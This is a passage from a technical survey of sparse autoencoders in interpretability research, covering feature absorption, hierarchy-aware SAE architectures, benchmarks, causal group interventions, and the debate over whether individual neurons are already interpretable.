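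The benchmark also corrects for the fact that children would appear too rarely if they were simply removed whenever their parent was absent. If a child should appear on 1% of inputs and its parent appears on 10%, the generator first selects the child with a probability of 10%. Requiring the parent to be present brings the child's frequency back to about 1%. A further correction accounts for competition between siblings.

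Interference is roughly $\sqrt{34/768} = 0.21$ times the strength of a typical feature, compared with $\sqrt{8/64} = 0.35$ in Plascencia's experiment. However, the benchmark may favour absorption because a child's strength rises and falls with its parent's.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE with 4,096 latents, deliberately fewer than the number of features. They matched each latent to the feature with the closest direction and measured how well the latent's activity identified that feature. The best design reached an average F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes trained with the correct labels reached 0.97. The activations therefore contained the information, but the SAEs did not fully separate it. The designs ranked in a similar order when the trees had six levels below the root.

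Even with a score of 0.88, the hierarchy can contain a serious error. Suppose one child accounts for 20% of a parent's occurrences, and the parent latent fires correctly on everything except that child. Its precision is 1, its recall is 0.8 and its F1 is 0.89, but the probability that it is active when this child is present is zero. Individual features can therefore have a high average score even when a link between parent and child is missing.

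### Why good reconstruction does not certify a hierarchy

In *SynthSAEBench*, the matching pursuit design had the best reconstruction but recovered the features poorly. It chooses latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso packed the same features into fewer dimensions, its reconstruction improved but its recovery got worse, because more overlap between features gave it more ways to build an activation from the wrong directions.

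Real models show a similar gap between reconstruction and reproducibility. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data from Gemma-2-2B. An SAE trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as one trained on 500 million, but only 2% of latents met a strict matching standard. With 50 million tokens, 29% did. Dictionaries with mostly different latents can therefore reconstruct the same activations almost equally well.

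This is because reconstruction depends only on the sum $\sum_i z_i d_i$, whereas a hierarchy depends on which latents are active together. With absorption, a child latent can be active without its parent while the sum stays the same. Requiring a sparse code rules out some alternative dictionaries, such as the 128 coordinate directions, but not one with absorption.

Peng and colleagues' uniqueness theorem connects exact reconstruction to the true features, but only for a non-redundant dictionary that uses no more active latents than the data have active features. Plascencia's SAEs were far from meeting that condition. Their codes were also too dense for Peng and colleagues' parent search, which requires a parent to be at least five times as common when its child is active as it is overall. A latent active on 45% of inputs can become at most 2.2 times as common, so the search would miss every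 parent with that frequency, even in data with 128 true parent-child pairs.

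## Do autoencoders designed for hierarchy find better ones?

If pressure towards sparsity makes ordinary SAEs absorb parent features into their children, a different training objective or architecture might keep both. Researchers have proposed several such designs since 2025. They may be less necessary if, as Peng and colleagues argue, a plain SAE recovers its lost parents once it has enough latents and enough of them are active.

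### Nested dictionaries

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, put the latents in a fixed order and trained several dictionaries at once, each inside the next like Russian dolls. For every size $m$ in a chosen set $\mathcal{M}$, the first $m$ latents must reconstruct the activation on their own:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{m \in \mathcal{M}} \Big\| a - b - \sum_{i \le m} z_i\, d_i \Big\|^2$$

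The earliest latents take part in every one of these reconstructions, so training pushes them towards broad, common features. Later latents can specialise.

The loss also penalizes absorption. Suppose the animal latent belongs to the smallest dictionary and the dog latent only to a larger one. For an input about a dog, the activation is $w_{\text{animal}} + w_{\text{dog}}$, with a squared length of 2. If the animal latent fires, the smallest dictionary has a squared error of 1. If the dog latent has absorbed the animal direction and the animal latent stays silent, the smallest dictionary's squared error is 2.

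Bussmann and colleagues first tested the Matryoshka SAE on a synthetic tree of features in 20 dimensions, in which a child could be present only with its parent. An ordinary SAE absorbed the parent features into the latents for their children, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the true directions with little overlap. In a small model trained on children's stories, an ordinary SAE with 300 latents had a latent for female words. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the latent for female words no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents also had a latent for "Lily", but its latent for female words still fired on the name.

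The largest test used a Matryoshka SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, with 65,536 latents and five nested dictionaries, the smallest of which had 2,048. At an L0 of 40, its absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a BatchTopK SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average instead of three. It explained 70% of the variance, compared with 72% for the BatchTopK SAE, and took about 50% longer to train.

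### Choosing latents one at a time

Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, changed the encoder instead. Theirs uses matching pursuit, an older algorithm that starts with the whole activation as the remainder $r$ and repeats three steps:

$$j = \arg\max_i\, (d_i \cdot r), \qquad z_j = d_j \cdot r, \qquad r \leftarrow r - z_j\, d_j$$

After each round, the remainder is perpendicular to the direction just used, so the next latent has to account for something else. The design suits a hierarchy in which directions at different levels are perpendicular and directions at the same level may overlap. Costa and colleagues took this idea from Park and colleagues and applied it to ordinary activations, although the evidence for it comes from whitened unembedding vectors.

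Their synthetic test had 11 parent concepts, three of which had three children each, and varied how much concepts at the same level overlapped. The ordinary SAEs absorbed parents but kept the similarities within each level. The Matryoshka SAE kept parents and children apart but made siblings point partly away from each other. Matching pursuit recovered both kinds of structure when the overlap was low or moderate, and got both wrong when it was high.

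The earlier example in which every input is a cat or a dog shows how nested training can push siblings apart. Suppose the smallest dictionary has one latent and the full one has three. With the true directions, the "pet" latent alone leaves an error of 1 on every input. The mixture (2 pet + cat + dog)/√6 leaves only 0.5, so using it lowers the training loss. Subtracting the mixture's contribution leaves (cat − dog)/2 for a cat and (dog − cat)/2 for a dog. The other two latents can reconstruct these remainders exactly, but their directions are then opposite, with a cosine similarity of −1, although "cat" and "dog" are perpendicular in the model. The mixture is a case of feature hedging that occurs in the smallest dictionary. The example is extreme, because "pet" never appears without "cat" or "dog".

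Matching pursuit chooses latents in sequence, but this does not prevent absorption. If a dictionary contains both the animal direction and the diagonal between animal and dog, a dog's activation has an inner product of 1.41 with the diagonal and only 1 with the animal direction. The algorithm therefore picks the diagonal first. Because the diagonal accounts for the whole activation, the algorithm does not go on to select the animal direction. In GPT-2, Cao and colleagues found considerably more absorption and splitting with matching pursuit than with a TopK SAE.

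In four vision models, matching pursuit explained more of the variance than other SAEs at the same L0. But good reconstruction is little evidence of a better hierarchy, as *SynthSAEBench* showed. Costa and colleagues present matching pursuit as a tool for testing assumptions about features and do not claim that it is a superior SAE.

### Parents that switch on their children

Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, built the hierarchy into the network. Each latent in their H-SAE's main dictionary is a parent with a small SAE of its own, which has 16 or 64 child latents. On each input, the H-SAE keeps the 32 most active parents (the set $K$) and lets each one add a single child:

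$$\hat a = \sum_{j \in K} \Big( z_j\, d_j + U_j\, s_j(V_j\, a) \Big)$$

$V_j$ maps the activation into a space of four or eight dimensions that belongs to parent $j$, $s_j$ is the small SAE in that space, and $U_j$ maps its output back. The SAE then represents a corgi as the dog direction plus whatever distinguishes a corgi from other dogs. The loss also includes a tenth of the reconstruction error from the parents alone, which trains them to be useful without their children.

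On Gemma-2-2B, the H-SAE reconstructed activations better than a TopK SAE and showed less absorption of first-letter features. It also duplicated fewer latents across languages. When Muchane and colleagues compared the eight most active latents for an English sentence with the eight for its French translation, an average of 9.8 of the 16 differed in the TopK SAE and 8.4 in the H-SAE. The reconstruction comparison favors the H-SAE, though, because it can have up to 64 active latents (32 parents with one child each), while the TopK SAE has 32.

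The H-SAE has the advantage of needing little computation, since it runs only the small SAEs whose parents are active. But the architecture prevents a child from firing without its parent, so the fact that children fire only with their parents is no evidence that the links are meaningful. An H-SAE trained on random vectors would have just as many parents and children. Muchane and colleagues support the links mainly with examples, such as a parent latent for marriage whose children represent divorce, engagement and weddings.

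### Parent links learned during training

A fixed number of children per parent is unlikely to suit every concept. Luo, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *From Atoms to Trees*, let the links change as training proceeds. They trained four SAEs together on Gemma-2-2B, with 2,048 to 16,384 latents and an L0 of about 50 each. Every 5,000 steps, the method links each latent to the one in the next smaller SAE with the most similar encoder direction. The 20% with the weakest matches get no parent. Training then adds a small penalty for each parent $p$ with children $C(p)$:

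$$\Big\| z_p\, d_p - \sum_{c \in C(p)} z_c\, d_c \Big\|^2$$

It also swaps some parents' contributions for those of their children at random, so that the two become interchangeable.

In this design, children replace their parent instead of adding detail to it. Each of the four SAEs reconstructs the whole activation, so a spaniel latent in the largest SAE also has to include the dog direction. When only one child is active, the penalty is zero only if the child contributes the same vector as the parent. This pulls siblings towards a common direction, but weakly, because the penalty's weight is only 0.01. Luo and colleagues observe that activations which trigger siblings lie close together, and they interpret this as reflecting the model's own geometry. Linking latents by their encoder directions would produce some of that closeness.

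For comparison, they trained four SAEs separately and linked them afterwards by the same rule. Joint training raised both the probability that a parent is active when its child is and the probability that a child is active when its parent is. They also predicted that a parent would be active whenever any of its children was, and measured the distance between prediction and reality by counting mismatches. This distance was 21.3 for the full method, 22.2 without the random swaps and 29.7 without the penalty. Since the penalty directly rewards this agreement, a language model's judgement is better evidence. Given examples for a parent and a child, the language model classified the jointly trained pairs as hierarchical more often.

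The largest of the four SAEs also scored 0.92 on resistance to absorption, compared with 0.84 for its separately trained counterpart, at almost the same reconstruction quality. Some child features still fired without their parents. Luo and colleagues could not tell whether this happened because of the method or because the activations were not fully hierarchical.

### A stricter test for a parent and child

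The designs so far treat implication as the main sign of a hierarchy. Cao and colleagues had shown that a very frequent or faintly active latent can pass that test with unrelated children, so their Tree SAE adds a condition on directions. For each child, they train a linear probe to recognise the tokens on which it fires, and take the probe's direction $d^*$ as the direction of the child's concept. The score for a pair is

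$$S(p, c) = \min\big(d^* \cdot d_c,\; d^* \cdot d_p\big)$$

Suppose the concept of a dog lies along $(w_{\text{animal}} + w_{\text{dog}})/\sqrt2$, with the parent latent along $w_{\text{animal}}$ and the child latent along $w_{\text{dog}}$, perpendicular to it. Each latent has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept, so the score is 0.71. A time latent that fires faintly on "Republican" has a direction that is little related to politics, so its cosine is low and reduces the pair's score.

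Direction alone is not enough either. For a latent that fires on "Monday", a latent for prefixes such as "Mon" and "Poly" matched the probe better than the time latent did. Cao and colleagues therefore require both conditions, one to ensure that the parent is broad enough and the other that it is about the same thing as the child.

A good parent and child can thus have perpendicular decoder directions. Among pairs with perfect implication, the absolute cosine between these directions averaged only 0.044 in a Tree SAE and 0.060 in a TopK SAE. Some of these pairs will be false, but the figures suggest that a search among neighbouring decoder directions would miss many hierarchies.

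The Tree SAE sets a child's activation to zero unless its parent is active, and uses a nested loss like the Matryoshka SAE's. Cao and colleagues show that, for a simplified pair of latents, the activation rule and the loss together favour a high score. Because a child assigned to the wrong parent may never fire, training periodically moves inactive children to parents that fire often or reconstruct badly.

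In tests on GPT-2 with about 24,600 latents, Cao and colleagues counted a pair as hierarchical if both of its directions were among the five closest to the child's probe. Tree SAEs had substantially more such pairs than TopK, Matryoshka or matching-pursuit SAEs, but the count favours them because they were designed to satisfy its definition of a hierarchical pair. They matched Matryoshka SAEs on absorption and reconstructed activations better. Tree SAEs also had more latents that never fire, and some of their links still violated the condition on directions.

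### Seven requirements

Each of these papers uses its own measure of success. Grandien and colleagues instead derived requirements from older work on taxonomies and checked six kinds of SAE against them.

| Requirement | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | Each latent stands for an understandable concept |
| Abstractness | A parent is broader than its child |
| Sibling similarity | Children of the same parent resemble one another |
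| Activation implication | The parent is active whenever the child is |
| Activation dominance | When both are active, the parent is usually at least as strong |
| Frequent refinement | When the parent is active, at least one child often is |
| Conditional correlation | The parent's strength rises with its children's |

The last four concern what happens on individual inputs. Implication is the conditional probability from the first section, $P(z_p > 0 \mid z_c > 0)$. For a parent $p$ with children $C(p)$, the other three measures are

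$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{dominance} &= P(z_p \ge z_c \mid z_p > 0,\; z_c > 0)\\
\text{refinement} &= P\big(z_c > 0 \text{ for some } c \in C(p) \mid z_p > 0\big)\\
\text{correlation} &= \rho\big(z_p,\; \max_{c \in C(p)} z_c\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

$\rho$ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rankings, computed only on inputs with at least one active child. None of the four needs to be perfect, since a photograph of an egg may be clearer evidence for "egg" than for "chicken", and an animal may belong to a species that has no latent.

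Abstractness is harder to measure without labels. Grandien and colleagues score each latent by how similar the images that activate it are to one another, assuming that a broad concept covers more varied images. Abstractness is the share of parent-child links in which the child has the higher score, and chance would give 0.5. ImageNet's hand-made hierarchy of image classes scored 0.94. But a latent with no coherent meaning also fires on varied images, so it looks broad by this measure.

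### Soft absorption

Suppose the animal latent has one child, for dogs, and that the two have these strengths on five photographs of dogs:

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog latent | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| Animal latent | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The animal latent is active on all five photographs, so implication is perfect and the usual kind of absorption is absent. But it is at least as strong as the dog latent only on the first two, so dominance is 2/5, or 0.4. The animal latent gets weaker as the dog latent gets stronger, so the rankings are exactly reversed and the conditional correlation is −1.

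Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption. The numbers above would arise if "animal" were present at strength 7 in every photograph and the dog latent's direction were $w_{\text{dog}} + 0.5\,w_{\text{animal}}$. A dog latent at strength 10 then supplies 5 units of the animal direction, leaving 2 for the animal latent. The reconstruction is exact, and the same two latents are active as in a faithful dictionary. An L1 penalty would favour this mixture because it lowers the sum of the strengths. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so its training objective neither favours nor corrects the mixture. Peng and colleagues identified this freedom in their theorem about families.

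### How the comparison builds its graphs

Most of the six designs do not specify which latents are parents, so Grandien and colleagues extracted a graph from co-activation on 500,000 images. They dropped latents active on fewer than 20 images, then drew a link from $p$ to $c$ if

$$\frac{\sum_{x:\; z_p,\, z_c > 0} z_c(x)}{\sum_{x:\; z_c > 0} z_c(x)} \ge 0.9$$

This is the implication measure with more weight on images where the child is strongly active. They removed latents whose children made up at least 5% of the dictionary, since these are often active regardless of content. They also removed top-level latents with fewer than five descendants. Finally, they deleted any direct link that a longer path made redundant.

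The threshold makes implication high in every extracted graph, so that measure is little help in judging which design is best. Fully absorbed pairs drop out, so the graph for an SAE with severe absorption may be small but still look good. The H-SAE's graph doesn't go through this extraction, so it includes all the built-in links, good and bad.

### Results on three vision encoders

All the SAEs had about 6,140 latents, of which Grandien and colleagues kept the 64 most active on each input. They trained the SAEs on image representations from CLIP, which learned from images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They also used activations at image-patch positions in Gemma-4 E2B, a language model that accepts images. The table shows the number of latents in each graph and the graph's greatest depth, both averaged over three training runs.

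| SAE | CLIP latents | Depth | DINOv2 latents | Depth | Gemma-4 latents | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 833 | 4.7 | 854 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sizes | 1,012 | 3.0 | 428 | 2.0 | 639 | 3.0 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,976 | 6.3 | 2,905 | 4.7 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 465 | 2.7 | 1,096 | 3.0 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | 0 | – | 245 | 1.3 |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 6,137 | 2.0 | 6,137 | 2.0 |

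The first Matryoshka SAE uses Bussmann and colleagues' design. The second has to reconstruct each input with its 64 most active latents, then with 128, and so on up to the whole dictionary. EWG-SAE divides the latents into groups with different sparsity penalties.

Graphs extracted from the same CLIP representations contained anywhere from none of the dictionary's latents to more than half of them. The designs ranked in broadly the same order for all three encoders. Grandien and colleagues conclude that the main difficulties come from SAE training rather than from the representations. This strongly supports the view that sparsity training shapes the hierarchies people find.

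The plain TopK SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its latents on CLIP belonged to the graph, with strong abstractness and sibling similarity, so ordinary training already produces latents that can be arranged sensibly. It did worse on individual images, where parent latents seldom activated with their children and their activation strengths were inconsistent, and EWG-SAE was no better.

Bussmann and colleagues' nested sizes improved the co-activation measures, but most of the latents in the graph were broad, and abstractness was close to chance. Nested sparsity gave the best overall results. One of its graphs had a latent for birds above one for chickens, and the chicken latent had children for roosters, hens and eggs. Another graph grouped swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions that use the same word for all of them.

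Some of the depth in these graphs comes from redundant latents. On CLIP, about 1,700 latents in the nested-sparsity SAE fired together with their closest sibling on more than half of the images that activated either one. Breadth differed most clearly between the first two levels, and latents below those levels had similar breadth. Graph sizes hardly varied between training runs, but *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that nested training does not guarantee that the same latents reappear.

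The H-SAE scored worst on meaning. Its children fired on images that were barely more alike than random ones, and abstractness was near zero, well below chance, because parents were almost always more specific than their children. In one example, the parent responded to kitchens and living rooms while its children had no clear connection to either. This looks more like a failure to learn coherent children than a reversed hierarchy. The result also covers only a small version of the design, with 361 parents, whereas Muchane and colleagues used thousands on text. With 32 parents active on each image, the average parent had to fire on about 9% of images.

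Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but almost no graph. The way the graph was built put it at a disadvantage, because once the algorithm has used one direction, it is unlikely to pick a similar one, so parents and children seldom fire together. Grandien and colleagues tried linking latents by the similarity of their activations instead. That produced a graph of about 500 latents on CLIP, but its abstractness was 0.03 and its implication only 0.12, so the original procedure does not seem to have hidden a good hierarchy.

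Soft absorption affected every design. Each had many parent features whose activation fell as their children's rose, even though its average conditional correlation was positive. Matryoshka training reduced ordinary absorption but did not eliminate soft absorption.

These results may not carry over to text. In CLIP and DINOv2, one representation covers a whole image, so "tennis" can count as the parent of "tennis racket" because both appear in the same image. In a language model, the SAE usually works on single tokens, and the word "racket" may be several words away from any mention of tennis. Even the Gemma-4 experiment used only image patches, with no text prompt.

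### Imposing a hierarchy or extracting one

Building links into an SAE can guarantee how latents behave. If a child can fire only with its parent, someone who wants to suppress everything about dogs can switch off one latent and its children will switch off too. The links are part of the trained network, so they do not depend on a threshold chosen afterwards. Training can also penalise absorption directly, which may save parent-child pairs that no later search could find.

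Extraction makes fewer assumptions about the concepts. It lets one parent have three children and another fifty, leaves unrelated latents unlinked, and can place "chicken" under both "bird" and "food", which a strict tree cannot. If the latents have no hierarchy, the graph can have no links, whereas the H-SAE has 5,776 links regardless of its training data. However, every fault in the dictionary carries over to the extracted graph, which captures only the relation that the linking rule measures.

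Grandien and colleagues suggest fixing the top of the hierarchy during training and discovering the lower levels more flexibly. They also suspect that SAEs will have to become less sparse. The designs with learned links lie between the two approaches. The comparison included neither Luo and colleagues' SAEs nor the Tree SAE, so the evidence that learned links work better still comes from the papers that proposed those designs.

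## Does the model use these groups in its computation?

A dictionary can contain a sensible tree of latents that the model doesn't use to compute its answers. To find out whether the model uses a group of latents, researchers have to change the group and observe the output. The evidence so far is mixed. Engels and colleagues changed Mistral's answers by moving its activations within a plane they had found by clustering weekday latents. Arora, Liu and colleagues found three similarly organised parts in Llama's activations, but could remove either of two of them with little effect.

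### What a group intervention has to show

Setting one latent to zero removes its contribution $z_i d_i$ from the activation, and setting a group $G$ to zero removes $\sum_{i \in G} z_i d_i$. If the model's answer changes, the model uses something in that sum, but a single latent may cause the whole effect.

Tight clusters also have an unfair advantage. If $m$ latents are active at strength 1 and every pair has a cosine similarity of $c$, the removed vector has length

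$$\sqrt{m + m(m-1)\,c}$$

Removing ten latents subtracts the sum of their contributions from the activation. If each contribution has length 1, the sum has length 3.2 when the latents are perpendicular and 7.4 when they form a cluster with pairwise cosines of 0.5. Removing the cluster therefore changes the activation more than twice as much, so it would probably do more damage even if the model didn't use the grouping.

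One can also compare the group's effect with the sum of its members' separate effects. Suppose a later layer computes $\min(1, z_1 + z_2)$ and both latents have strength 1. Removing either one alone leaves the result at 1, but removing both lowers it to 0, so testing latents one at a time would miss their role. Unrelated latents can interact too, because many steps in a language model saturate, so an interaction is evidence that the model uses the group only if it is larger than in comparable groups.

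Removing latents together is a poor test of whether the model uses them as a group when only one of them is active at a time. If only the Monday latent is active, removing all seven weekday latents has the same effect as removing that one. A better test is to replace Monday's contribution with Tuesday's and see whether the answer moves by one day while everything else stays the same.

| Control | Explanation it tests |
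|---|---|
| Random latents active on the same inputs, with the same removed length | Any disturbance of that size has the effect |
| The group's most influential latent alone, scaled to that length | One latent does all the work |
| Another group on the same topic | The model needs the topic but not this grouping |
| The whole procedure on an untrained model | The method finds convincing groups anywhere |

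Random latents may be too weak a baseline. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that a feature's downstream connections predict whether it will steer the model, so a random group with weak connections would have little effect anyway. The comparison with an untrained model matters because even causal analyses can yield plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, as Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

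Adding a group's directions to an activation is riskier than removing them. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) describes two trained vectors that each steered a language model towards a different task, but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated one. Another vector steered the model towards a different task at each of four strengths. Hewitt searched for vectors with these properties, so ordinary latents may seldom behave this way. Still, a group can have an effect that none of its members has without being a unit of the model's computation.

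### Interventions on parents and children

Absorption makes interventions on a parent latent misleading. If the dog latent has absorbed the animal direction, as the "short" latent absorbed the first-letter direction in Chanin and colleagues' experiment, setting the animal latent to zero on dogs changes nothing. An experimenter might conclude that the model does not use "animal" when it processes dogs.

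Under soft absorption, removing a broad latent removes only part of the feature, and how much it removes varies between inputs. In the earlier example of five dog photographs, "animal" always has a strength of 7, but the animal latent supplies 6 units of it in the first photograph and 2 in the last. Removing that latent therefore removes 86% of the feature in the first photograph and 29% in the last. A fair test of whether the model uses the broad concept would remove the animal direction from the whole family of latents and leave the parts that distinguish dogs from other animals.

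### Supernodes in Anthropic's attribution graphs

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, 2025) reports the best-known interventions on groups. The researchers studied Claude 3.5 Haiku with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer and helps predict what the blocks of neurons at that layer and later ones will add to the stream. The researchers used these latents to build attribution graphs, which show how strongly each active latent influences other latents and the answer on a single prompt.

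Several latents in a graph often have nearly the same meaning. The researchers merged these into supernodes by hand, without a clustering algorithm, choosing latents with related meanings and similar roles in the graph.

For the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". In the graph, a supernode for Dallas activates one for Texas, and a supernode for the word "capital" activates one for saying the name of a capital. Both routes lead to a supernode for saying "Austin". The Dallas supernode also links directly to the "Austin" supernode.

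To test the graph, the researchers suppressed one supernode at a time in the model itself, setting its latents to a negative multiple of their usual strength. Suppressing the Dallas supernode weakened the Texas one but hardly affected the one for saying a capital, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" supernode weakened the one for saying a capital and left the Texas one largely unchanged. When the researchers replaced the Texas latents' activations with those of California latents, taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

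Disturbing the two supernodes in the same way had different and predictable effects, so each serves as a control for the other. The California swap is stronger evidence, because general damage would not produce the right capital of a different state. These results are good evidence that the model looks up the state on its way to the answer, and that a group of latents can perform that step.

The experiments are much weaker evidence about clusters. People chose the supernodes after seeing what the latents did in the graph, so the experiments do not show that grouping latents by decoder direction or co-activation would have found the same sets. They also do not show that this division is the best one, since a group with two Texas latents missing and one Oklahoma latent added might have passed the same tests. Negative strengths are also outside the range that the latents reach on their own.

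Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the same kind of question without a learned dictionary. They found small sets of neurons for steps such as going from a city to its state, and steering these sets changed the model's answer. The intermediate step can therefore be found without a transcoder, though here too a set of units carried it.

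### Groups chosen by co-activation

In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) took SAE latents that were active together on a handful of prompts, such as prompts about countries and their capitals, and linked them across layers into components. Some components represented a concept, such as a country, and others a relation, such as "capital of". Removing a component changed the model's answers in predictable ways, and amplifying a different component produced the answer to a different question. Combining a new country component with a new relation component changed both parts of the answer together.

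This comes closer to a test of clusters than the Dallas experiment does, because the latents were selected by a rule. The components also captured concepts and relations more fully than individual latents did. But that comparison favours groups, because changing several latents usually moves the activation further than changing one. Also, latents that are active together across several layers may be successive stages of one computation, which is a different kind of group from similar directions within a single layer.

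### Latents that match a feature but never fire

A group may also contain latents that the SAE never uses for the concept in question. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* tested for this one latent at a time. It began with a toy network that had to store 32 known features in eight dimensions and kept 22 of them. It then compared two TopK SAEs with 128 latents each, one that allowed four active latents and one that allowed 13, which was deliberately too many.

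For each feature, it selected the latent with the most similar decoder direction, ignoring sign, and checked whether that latent fired when the feature was the only one present. It also removed the latent and divided the drop in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. This ratio is the ablation specificity, and a value near 1 means the intervention affects all the outputs about equally. Steering specificity is the corresponding ratio for switching the latent on when the feature is absent.

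| | Four active | 13 active |
|---|---|---|
| Features with a match of at least 0.90 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Matched latents that never fired | 2 | 3 |
| Median ablation specificity | 134 | 68 |
| Median steering specificity | 38 | 17 |

These numbers come from a second, fully reproducible run. The abstract highlights a figure from the first run, in which 17 of the 22 closest latents (77%) in the SAE with 13 active latents never fired. It describes these 17 as features that passed the 0.90 threshold, but the detailed results identify only one of them as passing. Most of the 17 cannot have passed, because that SAE recovered only 11% of the features at this threshold. In the second run, 3 of the 18 features that passed had a closest latent that never fired.

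All five silent latents in the table have the same cause. The toy network stored some features in pairs with opposite directions, as the theory of superposition predicts. The SAE learned one latent per pair, which fired for one feature and never for its opposite. In one pair, removing the latent had a specificity of 535 for the feature it fired on and 0 for the other. But forcing the latent to a negative value raised the other feature's output with a specificity of 310.

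Counting only positive cosines in the audit would have excluded these cases, because the latent would have matched only one feature of the pair. The encoder also cannot produce the negative value used for steering, so the result shows that the network responds both when the latent's direction is added and when it is subtracted. Clustering by cosine should therefore keep the sign. Otherwise a cluster can contain latents for opposite things, and tracking when its members fire will miss some of the effects their directions can have.

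The audit also covered a public SAE for GPT-2, using 83 concepts that the author defined with example sentences. Only seven concepts had a latent with a cosine of at least 0.5, and one of those latents never fired. The median ablation specificity was 1.6, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 5.3, so removing a latent typically affected its own concept little more than the others. One latent was the nearest match for eight concepts, including astronomy, cryptography and law, so grouping latents by concept label would have put it in all eight groups.

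### The return to neurons

These experiments treat latents, or groups of them, as possible units of the model's computation. SAEs became popular because neurons seemed unsuitable as units. Bricken and colleagues turned to SAEs because they believed the layer they studied had more features than neurons. In late 2026, several researchers challenged that belief.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an old image classifier whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. Cammarata blames the architecture, which overloaded the late layers, and the poor tools available at the time. With later improvements to the architecture and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

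In Cammarata's account, most of the remaining cases come from recursive generalization, in which a neuron comes to detect new things by extending what it already detects. One neuron detected "iy", then "diy", then "do it yourself", a phrase that does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result might think the network had grouped unrelated things. In preliminary checks of Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main job, 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that these shares depend on what counts as one thing.

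*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) reports the companion experiments on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many small blocks of neurons, called experts. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also sorted each neuron's activations into modes according to which neurons drive it and which use its output. Most neurons had a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A judge model given written descriptions of neurons identified the passages that activate them with 95% accuracy, though it only had to distinguish these from random text. The researchers accept that some neurons have unrelated roles.

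In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Shone and Dunlap examine what neurons add to the model's residual stream. Each neuron adds one fixed vector, scaled by its activation. If that vector carried two unrelated concepts, the neuron would add both whenever it fired, and other neurons would have to cancel the unwanted one. Shone and Dunlap found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fires for both John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and the apostle John, the author of a Gospel, but it adds "John" in both cases.

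This result depends on the method used to read the vectors. Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, which estimates what an activation will contribute to the output by averaging over many positions in text. According to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, some of those positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. A readout that finds the main concept in a vector could also miss the many weak ones that a supporter of superposition would look for.

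The sparsity result is also limited. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the loss within the same 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. In two mixture-of-experts models, much of the apparent selectivity came from how tokens were sorted before they reached the neurons. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks for tests on stranger text, such as gibberish, jailbreaks and patterns the model has to learn from the prompt.

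### What readable neurons would change about clusters

If these findings hold up, they weaken the case for SAEs trained on neuron activations, including those in which Bricken and colleagues first saw splitting. Some clusters in those SAEs might reflect single neurons. If two latents each have half of their squared length along the same neuron and are otherwise perpendicular, their cosine similarity is 0.5, and they share only that neuron, which the model already had. Recursive generalization would produce this kind of cluster, with one latent for "diy" and another for "do it yourself".

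The neuron findings also somewhat support the idea that broad concepts really divide into narrower ones. Cammarata trained versions of the improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes. Small versions had a single neuron for many kinds of car, and larger ones had neurons for particular cars. This pattern appeared without an SAE, so sparsity training cannot be its only source. But the model itself grew in this experiment, whereas feature splitting is observed across dictionaries of different sizes trained on the same model.

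In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that selected neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do. Successful steering with a cluster of latents therefore doesn't show that the cluster describes the model's computation better than a set of neurons does.

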